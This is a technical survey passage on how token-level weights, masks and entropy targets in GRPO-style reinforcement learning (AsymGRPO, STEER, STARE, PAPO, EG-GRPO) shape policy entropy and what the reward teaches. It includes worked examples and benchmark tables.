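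Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives GRPO, and setting both to 0 gives right answers a weight of +1 and wrong answers −1. Gu and colleagues started with both at 0 and raised one at a time. Raising $\beta_+$ kept entropy higher than in the starting recipe, improved accuracy and left fewer questions with no right answer. They call the extra entropy productive. Raising $\beta_-$ lowered entropy and also improved accuracy, so they call the lost entropy noisy and attribute it to failed answers. An ordinary entropy bonus raised entropy but barely changed the number of unsolved questions.

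They also propose a mechanism for the second effect. Wrong answers often share long openings with right ones, so penalizing a wrong answer also makes the right one less likely. A positive $\beta_-$ weakens penalties on questions where most answers fail. As $\beta_-$ rose from 0 to 0.5, each update increased the likelihood of right answers by a larger amount, but at 0.75 the increase was smaller than at 0.

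However, the opposite effects on entropy have a simpler explanation. Again, only the gap between $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ matters on average, and that gap is the question's weight in the batch. Raising $\beta_+$ from zero widens the gap for hard questions and narrows it for easy ones, and raising $\beta_-$ does the reverse. Cui and colleagues found that easy questions have higher covariance and therefore reduce entropy the most. Shifting weight towards them makes entropy fall faster, whether or not the lost entropy came from failed answers.

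Read in the same way, AsymGRPO's best setting, $\beta_+ = 0.9$ and $\beta_- = 0.4$, puts more weight on hard questions than GRPO does. The gap is 3.33 on a question that the model gets right a quarter of the time and 1.92 on one it gets right three-quarters of the time, while GRPO's gap is 2.31 on both.

On Qwen3-4B, this setting averaged 59.4% over five maths tests, compared with 56.5% for GRPO and 58.8% for GRPO with clip-higher. Gu and colleagues chose it by comparing a grid of settings on the same tests, which biases its score upward. Raising $\beta_-$ from 0.4 to 0.5 cut the score to 56.6%, so either the method needs careful tuning or single runs vary by a few points. On two other models, it beat GRPO by just over two points.

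### Which entropy is worth keeping

The token-level rules change the four cases in conflicting ways:

| Rule | Likely, rewarded | Unlikely, rewarded | Likely, penalised | Unlikely, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | A few dropped or held back |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, W-REINFORCE | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gaussian weight | Nearly unchanged | Weaker | Nearly unchanged | Weaker |
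| ReCo's ratio | Weaker as it rises | Nearly unchanged | Stronger as it falls | Nearly unchanged |

Cui and colleagues try to preserve entropy by restraining the updates that reduce it fastest, regardless of which answers it belongs to. Wang, Liu and colleagues want to keep entropy steady and accept weaker rewards for rare successes, whereas He, Fried and Welleck increase those rewards. Park, Hwang and colleagues want to keep alternatives open wherever the model is about to settle on one choice. Gu and colleagues want to keep uncertainty when it leads to new right answers and remove it when it comes with failure.

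The last position conflicts most directly with other evidence. When Yeo and colleagues restarted wrong answers partway through, Qwen3-4B recovered more than twice as often from uncertain stretches as from confident ones. Uncertain stretches of a failed answer therefore often gave the model a chance to recover, and a rule that prunes uncertainty everywhere would remove some of those chances.

The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Gu and colleagues report average accuracy over five or ten samples at a temperature of 0.4. At that temperature a model rarely samples its less likely ideas, so losing them would barely change the average. Zhu and colleagues and Park, Hwang and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of 64 to 256 attempts succeeds, so less likely ideas can raise the score even when most of them fail. A rule that prunes entropy can therefore do well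 on the first measure and poorly on the second. Neither AsymGRPO's main results nor the Gaussian weight's include pass@k at large $k$.

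## Weights set by estimated entropy change, and control by a target

The rules described so far select tokens by one or two properties, regardless of the effect on entropy. Two other methods adjust token weights to control entropy. STEER, from Hao and colleagues, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and shrinks the updates with the largest estimates. STARE, from Luo and colleagues, slightly changes the weights of surprising tokens, but only while policy entropy is below a chosen level.

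### STEER: smaller weights for larger changes

STEER uses the simpler estimate of entropy change, which counts only the change in the sampled token's own logit. With the importance ratio $r$ and the clipping factor $c$ included, the estimate for a token with probability $p$ is proportional to

$$\Omega = -c\,r\,A\,p(1-p)(\ln p + H)$$

This form follows the paper's appendix. The formula in the main theorem, applied to a single sampled token, lacks the factor $p$ and would give the rarest tokens the largest estimates, so the choice of formula affects which tokens STEER damps.

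The trainer divides the size of each estimate by the largest in the batch and converts the result into a weight:

$$w = \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max|\Omega|}\right)$$

Hao and colleagues set $\alpha$ so that the lowest possible weight is 0.7. A token with no effect on entropy keeps a weight of 1, one with half the largest effect gets 0.84, and the one with the largest gets 0.7. In the earlier ten-sample batch, the weights are:

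| Sampled token and result | Estimated effect on entropy | Size relative to largest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, right | Falls | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 0.7, wrong | Rises | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.2, right | Rises | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.2, wrong | Falls | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 0.1, wrong | Falls | 1.00 | 0.70 |

These weights change the mean effect per token from −0.076 to −0.057, as calculated with the full entropy formula. Most of that reduction comes from a smaller overall step, since giving every token the average weight of 0.80 would give −0.061. STEER is more selective in a real batch, where one extreme token among many thousands sets the scale and most others fall far below it. In the first ten training steps, most weights stayed close to 1.

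The formula uses the absolute value of $\Omega$, so it damps updates that raise entropy as well as those that lower it. Hao and colleagues argue that a model with too much entropy rarely samples a useful line of reasoning, so many answers get no reward. They support this by varying the clipping limits of plain GRPO. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.8 made entropy grow late in training, and average maths accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.3%. Lowering the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.2 pushed entropy towards zero, and accuracy fell to 42.0%. The usual limits gave the best accuracy in both sweeps, even though entropy also collapsed under them. The sweeps are therefore stronger evidence of harm from large entropy growth than of harm from ordinary entropy collapse.

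### STEER's results with and without clipping

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER averaged 48.6% over six maths tests and two training runs, compared with 44.2% for GRPO, also over two runs. Clip-Cov, the best of the other entropy methods, reached 45.7%. STEER also beat GRPO by 2.4 points on a 1.5B model and 2.3 points on a 14B model. It had the highest pass@256, pass@512 and pass@1024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. When Hao and colleagues added STEER to two other training algorithms, RLOO and OPO, each improved by only about one point.

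The smooth weighting curve seems to matter. Replacing it with a weight of 0.7 for the 20% of tokens with the largest estimates and 1 for all others reduced average accuracy from 48.6% to 46.5%, while a straight line from 1.2 down to 0.7 gave 48.0%. Results were similar with minimum weights between 0.5 and 0.8. None of these tests assigned the same weights to random tokens, so they do not show how much the entropy estimate itself contributes.

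The coding experiments compared STEER only with GRPO, using three Qwen2.5-Coder models. Scores are in per cent:

| Test | 3B, GRPO → STEER | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.4 → 24.9 | 28.5 → 29.2 | 29.3 → 31.8 |
| In-house code editing | 39.7 → 41.2 | 40.1 → 41.9 | 42.6 → 45.1 |
| Zeta, a public code-editing test | 17.4 → 19.3 | 22.0 → 24.0 | 22.3 → 24.1 |

Every difference favours STEER, but the two smallest gains on LiveCodeBench amount to one or two of its 279 problems. Hao and colleagues describe the gains as at least 1%, but the smallest ones reach 1% only as relative improvements, not in percentage points.

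They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping limits of 0.01 and 6, which almost removes clipping. Entropy tended to collapse with GRPO and with the additive entropy term, and it rose rapidly with an ordinary entropy bonus. With STEER, it fell at first and then held steady. STEER averaged 48.5%, the entropy bonus 46.0%, Clip-Cov 45.8% and GRPO 44.9%. GRPO scored slightly higher than it did with ordinary clipping, so almost removing clipping did not by itself harm accuracy at sixteen updates per batch. Tian and colleagues used 1,024 updates, which would be a harder test.

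### STARE: a small boost below a target

STARE repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Measure the mean entropy over all tokens. If it is 0.3 or higher, train with ordinary GRPO.
2. If it is lower, rank the tokens in rewarded answers by surprisal and multiply the advantage of the top 10% by 1.1.
3. In the two-sided version, also rank the tokens in penalised answers and multiply the advantage of the top 10% by 0.9.

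The second step strengthens rewards on unlikely tokens and the third weakens penalties on them. By the four-case table, both changes should raise entropy.

Rises and falls in entropy nearly cancel over a long answer, so the critical weight is only slightly above one, and a weight of 1.1 can be enough.

STARE ranks tokens by surprisal instead of computing the exact threshold above which rewarding a token lowers entropy. Luo and colleagues say that finding this threshold at every position would take too much computation because it requires the full next-token distribution. But ranking saves less computation than this suggests, since STARE already needs the full distribution to measure entropy. One more sum over the same probabilities would give the sign of each token's effect on entropy.

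The ranking is also imperfect. Early in training, only about 60% of the selected tokens in rewarded answers were tokens that raise entropy when rewarded, though the share grew to about 95% over 1,000 steps. A token can be surprising compared with the rest of the batch and still be the most likely choice at its position, if the remaining probability there is spread over many candidates. If one candidate has probability 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, rewarding the first lowers entropy, even though its surprisal of 0.69 nats may put it in the batch's top tenth. The net effect of the selected tokens was still to raise entropy throughout the run.

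### What the weight and the target contribute

Luo and colleagues ran their ablations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mostly with one update per batch. Their baseline is GRPO that skips groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Without a target, entropy grew steadily even at a weight of 1.05, and training diverged at 2.0. With a target of 0.3, every weight they tried from 1.05 to 1.5 brought entropy into a band around that value, so the exact weight matters much less when there is a target.

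Entropy also stayed in the band when STARE boosted between 5% and 20% of rewarded tokens. At 40%, it settled between 0.1 and 0.2, below the target. Based on the formula, a likely reason is that a larger share includes more tokens whose rewards lower entropy.

After 1,000 steps, the target accounted for slightly less than half of the gain in accuracy. The scores are in per cent:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
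|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.2 | 17.3 |
| Weight of 1.1, no target | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| Target applied to each token's entropy | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| Target applied to each answer's mean entropy | 37.6 | 19.3 |
| Target applied to the batch's mean entropy | 38.0 | 20.0 |
| Weight that adapts to entropy, best setting | 37.7 | 19.5 |

Luo and colleagues attribute the weaker results for tokens and single answers to noisy estimates, which make the boost switch on and off too often. The token version also selects different tokens, boosting surprising ones only at positions with entropy below 0.3, where the model was fairly confident. Liu and colleagues suspect that rare tokens at such positions are accidents of sampling.

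A fixed rule that gave extra weight to tokens with probability below 0.1 scored 38.9% on AIME 2024 after 4,000 steps, compared with 44.2% for STARE. The paper describes the rule as applying to all such tokens, which may include those in penalised answers. If so, the rule strengthens updates that lower entropy as well as those that raise it, and the comparison does not isolate the benefit of ranking.

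### Changing each of the four cases

STARE can act on any of the four cases. Luo and colleagues tested each case alone and four pairs of cases. "Unlikely" means the 10% of tokens with the highest surprisal among rewarded or penalised tokens, and "likely" means the 10% with the lowest.

| Change in weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 37.1 | 17.7 |
| Unlikely rewarded up (default) | 44.2 | 23.8 |
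| Likely rewarded down | 40.5 | 20.3 |
| Likely penalised up | 39.6 | 21.6 |
| Unlikely penalised down | 42.1 | 19.9 |
| Unlikely rewarded up, likely penalised up | 43.1 | 23.5 |
| Unlikely rewarded up, unlikely penalised down (two-sided) | 42.5 | 24.2 |
| Likely rewarded down, likely penalised up | 39.9 | 20.8 |
| Likely rewarded down, unlikely penalised down | 41.7 | 22.6 |

All eight variants beat the baseline on both tests and slowed the loss of entropy. This is surprising for the variants that change only likely tokens. The model is nearly certain at about half of all positions, so the tokens with the lowest surprisal probably have gradients close to zero, and changing their weights should have almost no effect.

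The variant that changes both groups of likely tokens should therefore have almost no effect, yet it gained 2.8 points on AIME 2024 and 3.1 on AIME 2025. Either runs vary by several points, or the weights have an indirect effect that the entropy formula doesn't include. The default scored 4.3 and 3.0 points higher than this variant, which may be a fairer estimate of what boosting unlikely rewarded tokens adds.

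### Training for thousands of steps

In the longest comparison, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps. The baseline's entropy approached zero within the first 1,000 steps, and its AIME scores then levelled off. STARE kept entropy near 0.3, and its scores kept rising until the end. Its pass@32 was higher throughout, and its answers continued to get longer.

STARE's lead on AIME 2024 grew from 2.8 points after 1,000 steps to 7.1 points in the longer runs, so a short experiment could miss much of the benefit of preventing collapse. STARE also worked with four updates per batch, scoring 43.8% on AIME 2024 and 22.1% on AIME 2025.

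Average accuracy over six maths tests also rose on other models, in per cent:

| Model | Baseline | STARE | Two-sided STARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to use tools | 53.9 | 59.4 | 60.4 |

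The two-sided version had the higher average on every model, but by at most one point. These scores do not show that STARE is better than STEER, because the papers used different training set-ups. The STARE paper's baseline averaged 49.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above STEER's published 48.6%.

### Limiting change or steering to a level

STEER and two-sided STARE both weaken penalties for unlikely tokens, but they handle rewards for unlikely tokens differently. STEER reduces the weight because the update may change entropy too much, while STARE raises it when entropy is low because the update increases entropy.

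STEER sets no target for entropy. After training with it, entropy was 0.85 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.38 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.22 and 0.04 under GRPO. STEER damps every large change in entropy, which slows both rises and falls but does not restore entropy once it has fallen. STARE can restore it if its boost is strong enough at the current level of entropy.

Luo and colleagues prove that entropy stays in a band around the target if the boosted update raises entropy whenever it is below the target, ordinary GRPO lowers it whenever it is at or above the target, and no single step changes entropy by more than half the band's width. The second assumption can fail. STARE has no way to push entropy down, so it would stay switched off in a run like the *DAPO* run Zhao and colleagues reported, where entropy climbed above 3 nats.

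Other controllers can both raise and lower entropy. The entropy-guided rule in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* gradually strengthens rewards when entropy is above its target, which pushes entropy down. *EntroPIC* (2025) adjusts the weights of training samples by proportional-integral control, a standard engineering method that responds to both the current distance from the target and the total distance over earlier steps. In principle, responding to the total corrects a persistent gap, such as the one STARE left when it boosted 40% of tokens.

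PAPO, from Zhang and colleagues, follows the trend in entropy instead of a fixed level, and gives separate weights to entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates. After a short warm-up with equal weights, it compares the current rate of decline with the rate during the warm-up:

$$q = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s - s_{\text{ref}}}{-s_{\text{ref}}},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad w_{\text{lower}} = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\,q^2, \qquad w_{\text{raise}} = \frac{1}{w_{\text{lower}}}$$

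Here $s$ is the smoothed change in entropy per step, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of $s$ from the warm-up, which is negative. If entropy is still falling at the warm-up rate, $q$ is 0 and PAPO weakens the entropy-lowering updates most. If entropy has stopped falling, $q$ is 1 and PAPO gives them slightly more weight than other updates. At very low entropy, PAPO returns to equal weights, whereas STARE would apply its boost.

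Across six maths tests, PAPO beat *DAPO* by an average of 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 on Qwen2.5-14B, smaller gains than STARE's over its baseline. When Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the control, stronger protection of entropy slowed the growth in reward and lowered its final level. Weaker protection brought faster gains at first, then collapse.

### Choosing the target

Luo and colleagues chose their target of 0.3 by testing four levels on Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 4,000 steps:

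| Target entropy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no target | 37.1 | 17.7 |
| 0.1 | 40.4 | 20.5 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 23.1 |
| 0.3 | 44.2 | 23.8 |
| 0.4 | 42.8 | 21.6 |

Performance was best at intermediate targets, but scores at 0.2 and 0.3 differ by one point or less. The target was also chosen on the same AIME tests used in the main results, which favours the chosen value. Cui and colleagues had earlier varied entropy with their covariance methods and found no relation between its level and accuracy.

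Accuracy gains depend on more than the entropy level. The entropy-guided rule in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* held the same model's entropy near 0.2 and improved average accuracy by only 0.7 points over GRPO. With a target of 0.2, STARE gained more than five points on each AIME test. The training runs and tests differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of updates to strengthen and the length of training can matter more than the entropy target.

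A good target for one model may not suit another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts with an entropy of about 0.37, so a target of 0.3 keeps it close to that level. Hao and colleagues found that starting entropy and its rate of decline vary with the model, and that the training data also affect how entropy changes. Luo and colleagues used 0.3 as the default for every model and had good results, but they tested other targets on only one of them.

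Policy entropy can also fall because the model is right more often, as in the earlier example where it dropped from 0.5 to 0.34. A controller with a target of 0.4 would respond to this improvement by pushing entropy back up.

The best entropy level may also change during training. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which restores some of the gradient that clipping removes, found that high, stable entropy helped early in training and that a gradual decline helped later. When entropy drifted upwards late in one run, changing one of the method's coefficients made it settle and then fall, and performance improved further. STARE's tests held each target fixed for the whole run, so they do not show whether a declining target would have done better than 0.3.

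## How token masks and weights distort what the reward teaches

A token weight that controls entropy can also change which tokens the model learns to prefer. Some weights create a preference that the rewards don't support. The effect depends on whether the weight varies only with position, with the sampled token, or with both the token and the sign of the advantage.

### What a weight does to the average update

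Suppose many answers pass through the same position. Let $\pi_v$ be the probability of candidate $v$, $w_v$ its weight, and $\bar A_v$ the average advantage of the answers that continue with it. Averaging the update over all the candidates that the model might sample gives the change in each logit, per unit step, at the first update on a batch:

$$\Delta z_v = \pi_v\Big(w_v\bar A_v - \sum_a \pi_a w_a \bar A_a\Big)$$

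This formula and the three cases below follow from the definition of the update, not from experiments. A candidate's logit rises if its weighted advantage is above the average for that position and falls if it is below.

At the position with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average advantages in the ten-sample batch were +0.233, −0.204 and −1.225. Without weights, the logits change by +0.163, −0.041 and −0.123. A weight that depends only on the position multiplies all three changes by the same factor, so training still raises the first candidate's probability and lowers the third's.

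Such a weight does change how much the position counts, because all positions share the model's parameters. When two positions pull a parameter in opposite directions, their weights help decide the result. He and colleagues give a reason to favour uncertain positions. They measure how much the next-token distribution would change, on average, if we knew whether the answer was right, and prove that this change cannot exceed the position's entropy. In the earlier example, the change is 0.19 nats for the two methods of proof and zero for the two synonyms, although the entropy is the same.

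Experiments in the HAPO paper show that the choice of positions matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024 when it trained on the low-entropy tokens of correct answers instead of the high-entropy ones. With 256 attempts per question, the model trained on low-entropy tokens did worse than the untrained model. HAPO itself is much milder than these masks. With its published settings, it changes each advantage by at most 10% according to the position's entropy, so the sign never changes.

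Some weights depend on the sampled token but appear to depend only on the position. CreditFilter ranks each position against all others in the answer, including later ones. If one candidate token leads to a long, confident calculation and another to a hesitant discussion, the same position ranks higher in the first answer and gets more weight there.

A weight that depends directly on the sampled token rescales the advantages of competing candidates, which can reverse their order. For example, Advantage Reweighting with $\alpha = 0.3$ gives two candidates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 weights of 0.97 and 0.73. If their average advantages are +0.4 and +0.5, the weighted values are +0.388 and +0.365, so the update makes the second candidate less likely even though its average advantage is higher.

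The reversal is possible because GRPO compares an answer with the average for the question, not with the average at each position. Late in a sound argument, most continuations succeed, and every candidate token can have a positive average advantage. Damping unlikely tokens then favours likely ones. Late in a failing argument, every candidate can have a negative average advantage, and the same damping favours unlikely tokens. If every candidate's average advantage is zero, the weight creates no preference.

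### A push without evidence

A weight that depends on both the token and the sign of the advantage can create a preference from nothing. Suppose the advantage is +1 or −1 at random, regardless of which token the model sampled. The rewards then contain no information about the tokens, and without weights the average update is zero. Now multiply the advantage of unlikely tokens by 1.1, but only when it is +1. Their average advantage becomes

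$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0.05$$

while that of the likely tokens remains zero. At the three-candidate position, if the second and third candidates count as unlikely, the logits change by −0.0105, +0.0070 and +0.0035 per unit step. The model drifts towards the unlikely candidates although they are no better.

Any weight that takes the value $w_+$ for rewarded tokens and $w_-$ for penalised ones splits into two parts:

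$$w\,A = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{2}\,A + \frac{w_+ - w_-}{2}\,|A|$$

The first part is an ordinary weight. The second is a bonus (a penalty if $w_-$ is larger) that the token receives whether the answer was right or wrong. If the bonus is the same for every candidate at a position, it cancels in the average update, which is roughly what happens when a method reduces all rewards equally. If the bonus differs between candidates, it pushes the model towards some of them.

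With random advantages of +1 and −1, the tokens that each rule selects would have these average advantages:

| Rule | Weight if rewarded | Weight if penalised | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Reweighting, at probability 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| STARE | 1.1 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Two-sided STARE | 1.1 | 0.9 | +0.10 |
| Clip-Cov, if it masks one eligible token in fifty | 1 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
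| STAPO | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |

STAPO's push is ten times as strong as STARE's and in the opposite direction, but it applies to far fewer tokens. Ordinary clipping is a similar method, because it masks tokens based on their probability ratio and the sign of the advantage. Park, Kim and colleagues found that entropy fell during training with random rewards, which shows that such a push can accumulate over a real training run.

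A small weight can erase or reverse small differences in success rate between candidate tokens, but large differences survive. Suppose the advantages are +1 and −1, and a likely token leads to a right answer half the time. If STARE's weight of 1.1 multiplies an unlikely alternative's positive advantages, that token has the same average advantage with a success rate of only 47.6%. The weight therefore cancels a gap of 2.4 percentage points and reverses smaller ones. If the likely token succeeds 90% of the time, the unlikely one needs 85.7% to match it.

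At most positions, however, the choice of token probably has little effect on the result, so the reward provides little signal to counter the push. In the earlier example with one decisive position and 99 irrelevant ones, the latter supplied more than 99% of the sum that the extra weight acts on. Most of the entropy that a small weight adds in such a batch therefore comes from positions where the choice of token doesn't affect the reward, and it may appear as varied wording instead of varied reasoning.

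### The drift as a deliberate exploration bonus

A designer could defend this drift as intentional. A model that has almost stopped trying alternatives cannot discover whether they work, so it may be reasonable to give it a small incentive to try them. Giving rewarded and penalised tokens the same weight of 1.1 would remove the push, but it would also remove the rise in entropy at positions where the choice doesn't matter, because the push is the method's only effect there.

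Adding terms to a reward in order to guide learning is called reward shaping, and some methods do something similar in the open. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis*, train a model that first plans an image in words and then generates it token by token. Their method, EG-GRPO, replaces the advantage with

$$\tilde A_{i,t} = M_{i,t}\,A_i + U_{i,t}\,\lambda\,\bar H_{i,t}$$

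$M$ is zero for the 20% of positions with the lowest entropy and one elsewhere. $U$ is one for the 50% with the highest entropy and zero elsewhere. $\bar H$ is a position's entropy divided by its largest possible value, and the trainer treats it as a fixed number.

Song and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that the bonuses add back the update size that the mask removes. If every advantage has size 1, the mask removes 0.2 per token on average, and spreading this over half the tokens gives an average bonus of 0.4. A penalised token is rewarded instead if its position's entropy is more than 2.5 times the average for the top half, because its bonus then exceeds 1. HAPO's limit prevents such reversals.

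Unlike STARE's push, EG-GRPO's bonus depends only on the position, so it cancels in the average first update. The same is true of the additive term in *Reasoning with Exploration*.

Song and colleagues argue that the bonus preserves the points at which GRPO would stop changing the model, because $\lambda$ shrinks to zero when all the advantages are zero. But $\lambda$ depends on the advantages' absolute values, which don't cancel the way advantages of +1 and −1 do. The argument therefore holds only for batches in which all the rewards within each group are identical. Song and colleagues combine scores for human preference, object placement and answers to questions about the image into the reward, so exact ties should be rare.

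STARE's push also vanishes in unanimous groups, because multiplying a zero advantage by 1.1 still gives zero. Its entropy target is a more useful stopping rule, since it switches off the extra weight once entropy reaches 0.3. The defence is therefore fairly convincing for a small weight with a target, but weaker for a large or permanent weight. A weight of 2 gives an average push of 0.5, and STARE diverged at that weight without a target.

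The push also doesn't distinguish promising alternatives from poor ones. It raises the probability of "wait" and of a misspelling equally if both are unlikely and each appears in as many right answers as wrong ones. Filters such as Lp-Reg's are designed to make that distinction separately.

### When opposing updates cancel

The derivation above treats each position independently. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* argues that interactions between positions let GRPO assign credit to individual tokens, even though each answer gets only one reward. The paper measured every token's log-probability before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, and the shares that rose and fell were almost the same in right answers as in wrong ones. Most of this pattern disappeared when the update used only right answers.

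The proposed cause is the coupling described earlier between low-confidence occurrences of the same token. Considering only the last layer, the effect of one occurrence on another is proportional to

$$\langle h_j, h_k\rangle\,(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$$

where $h$ is the model's internal representation of a position and $p$ is the token's probability there. If the representations are similar, two occurrences with probability 0.3 have a factor of 0.49, while two with probability 0.99 have a factor of only 0.0001. A phrase that appears equally in right and wrong answers receives opposing updates, which largely cancel. A step that appears mainly in right answers keeps most of its reward.

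A one-sided weight upsets this balance. Let $m_i$ measure how strongly answer $i$ contains some feature, such as a phrase, and let $\bar m$ be its average over the group. The total push on the feature is

$$\sum_i w_i A_i m_i = \sum_i w_i A_i (m_i - \bar m) + \bar m \sum_i w_i A_i$$

With equal weights, the last term is zero because the group's advantages add up to zero. Suppose four right answers have an advantage of +1 and four wrong ones −1, and a stock phrase appears five times in each. If its occurrences in the right answers are given a weight of 1.1, the phrase gets a net push of 2. With the same weight, a useful step that appears once in each right answer and never in a wrong one gets a push of 4.4. The stock phrase therefore receives almost half as much reinforcement as the useful step, although its presence doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

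Dropping terms can make the update longer. If the gradients for the same eight answers each have a length of 1 and every pair has an inner product of 0.5, the full update has a squared length of 4. Masking the four wrong answers raises this to 10, because their gradients no longer cancel the part they share with the gradients for the right answers.

Plain GRPO doesn't balance rewards and penalties perfectly either, because its advantages add up to zero over answers, not over tokens. If wrong answers are longer, words that appear in both right and wrong answers receive more penalties than rewards. The 80/20 mask ignores the sign of the advantage, but it can also disturb the balance. If wrong answers contain more uncertain positions, the mask keeps more penalised tokens than rewarded ones.

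To test the coupling, the paper compared an ordinary update with one that left out a chosen set of tokens, to see how the omission changed the probability of another token. Leaving out random tokens made the other token less likely in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. Leaving out occurrences of the same token that the model had also predicted with low confidence made it less likely in 75% of cases. When the omitted tokens met only one of these two conditions, the figure was 66% for one condition and 43% for the other. Omitting tokens that met both conditions changed the other token's log-probability by about 0.03 on average, or its probability by roughly 3%.

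These tests used plain gradient steps instead of Adam. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each parameter's gradient, which would hide differences in gradient size between tokens. Plain steps make the coupling easier to measure, but its size is less certain in ordinary training, where most trainers use AdamW, a variant of Adam.

The closest test of a one-sided mask compared two updates from the same model and the same set of answers, one using every answer and the other using only the correct ones. The correct-only update mainly strengthened formatting and template tokens, while the full update shifted towards nouns, verbs and connecting words. This supports the idea that wrong answers help cancel rewards on stock phrases. The test removed whole answers, so extending the result to a small weight on a few tokens is an inference.

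The paper also checked whether the surviving updates favoured useful tokens. It estimated each sampled token's value by comparing the success rates of 256 continuations generated with the token in place and 256 generated from just before it. Tokens that GRPO made more likely had higher value on average than those it made less likely, in both right and wrong answers. This gap was widest among the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy and smaller at stricter entropy thresholds. The gap was measured in thousandths, so the credit at any single token is weak.

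Putting right and wrong answers into separate updates made training worse, as the hypothesis predicts. Two changes to the batches went in the opposite direction. One kept all answers to a question in the same update, and the other balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers. Average accuracy over six maths tests, in per cent, was:

| Model | GRPO | Questions kept together | Balanced answers | Both |
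|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain came against a baseline that had collapsed, so the gains of 1.7 to 4.2 points on the other two models are a fairer guide. They suggest that a token method could lose some of its benefit if it disrupts a balance that was already helping. Balancing also discards some answers, so each update needs more sampling.

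### Denominators, thresholds and tool output

Two trainers can apply the same mask and still make different updates if they divide by different token counts. The sum over tokens is divided by $L$, the number of tokens in the batch. If a mask keeps 200,000 of a million tokens, dividing by the number of kept tokens instead makes the gradient five times as large. With plain gradient steps, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by five, so a comparison with unmasked training would test the mask and the higher learning rate together.

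Adam mostly cancels this difference when it is a constant factor, because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The factor still matters if the share of kept tokens changes during training, or if the loss contains another term averaged over all tokens, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If a fifth of the tokens are kept, dividing only the reward term by the number of kept tokens makes it five times as strong relative to the penalty.

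The error is worse if the trainer averages within each answer first. Suppose two answers have 1,000 tokens each, and the mask keeps 10 in the first and 400 in the second. Dividing by the number of kept tokens gives each kept token in the first answer 40 times the weight of one in the second, so a rule meant to compare positions mostly changes the balance between answers.

A threshold also depends on which tokens the trainer compares. Large batches rarely fit on one device, so trainers split them into smaller ones. Suppose two small batches have 1,000 tokens each, with 50 of the 400 most uncertain tokens in the first and 350 in the second. A global 20% rule keeps those 400 tokens. A separate threshold for each small batch keeps 200 from each, which replaces 150 of the most uncertain tokens in the second batch with 150 less uncertain ones from the first. Changing the number of devices could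 therefore change which tokens the rule keeps.

Such differences can be large, as when Zhao and colleagues applied the 20% rule within each answer. Choosing the scope deliberately can therefore help, but results are hard to reproduce when it is set by accident. Song and colleagues rank tokens within each answer and treat text and image tokens separately, so neither kind can take up the whole selection. HAPO compares entropy with the average over a question's group of answers, so its weights change if the trainer splits the group before computing that average. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* notes that verl by default divides batches by token count to balance the load between devices, which can separate answers to the same question.

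Rules that select very few tokens are especially sensitive to small batches. Clip-Cov's share of 0.02% amounts to 0.8 tokens in a batch of 4,000, so whether the trainer masks one token or none depends on rounding. Its covariance score also subtracts the average advantage, so every score is zero if a small batch contains only right answers with the same advantage.

When a model calls a search engine or runs a program, the trainer inserts the returned text into the answer. The model did not choose those tokens, so the loss must exclude them. Otherwise, rewarding a right answer would train the model to write search results itself, which encourages it to invent them.

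Token selection makes the mistake of including tool output more damaging, because the model often finds that text hard to predict. Suppose an answer contains 400 tokens from the model and 600 from a search engine. A rule that keeps the 200 most uncertain tokens could take nearly all of them from the search results. If the trainer removes tool output only after selection, almost nothing remains to train on. The trainer should exclude tool output before it computes thresholds, averages or policy entropy, and leave it out of the denominator too.

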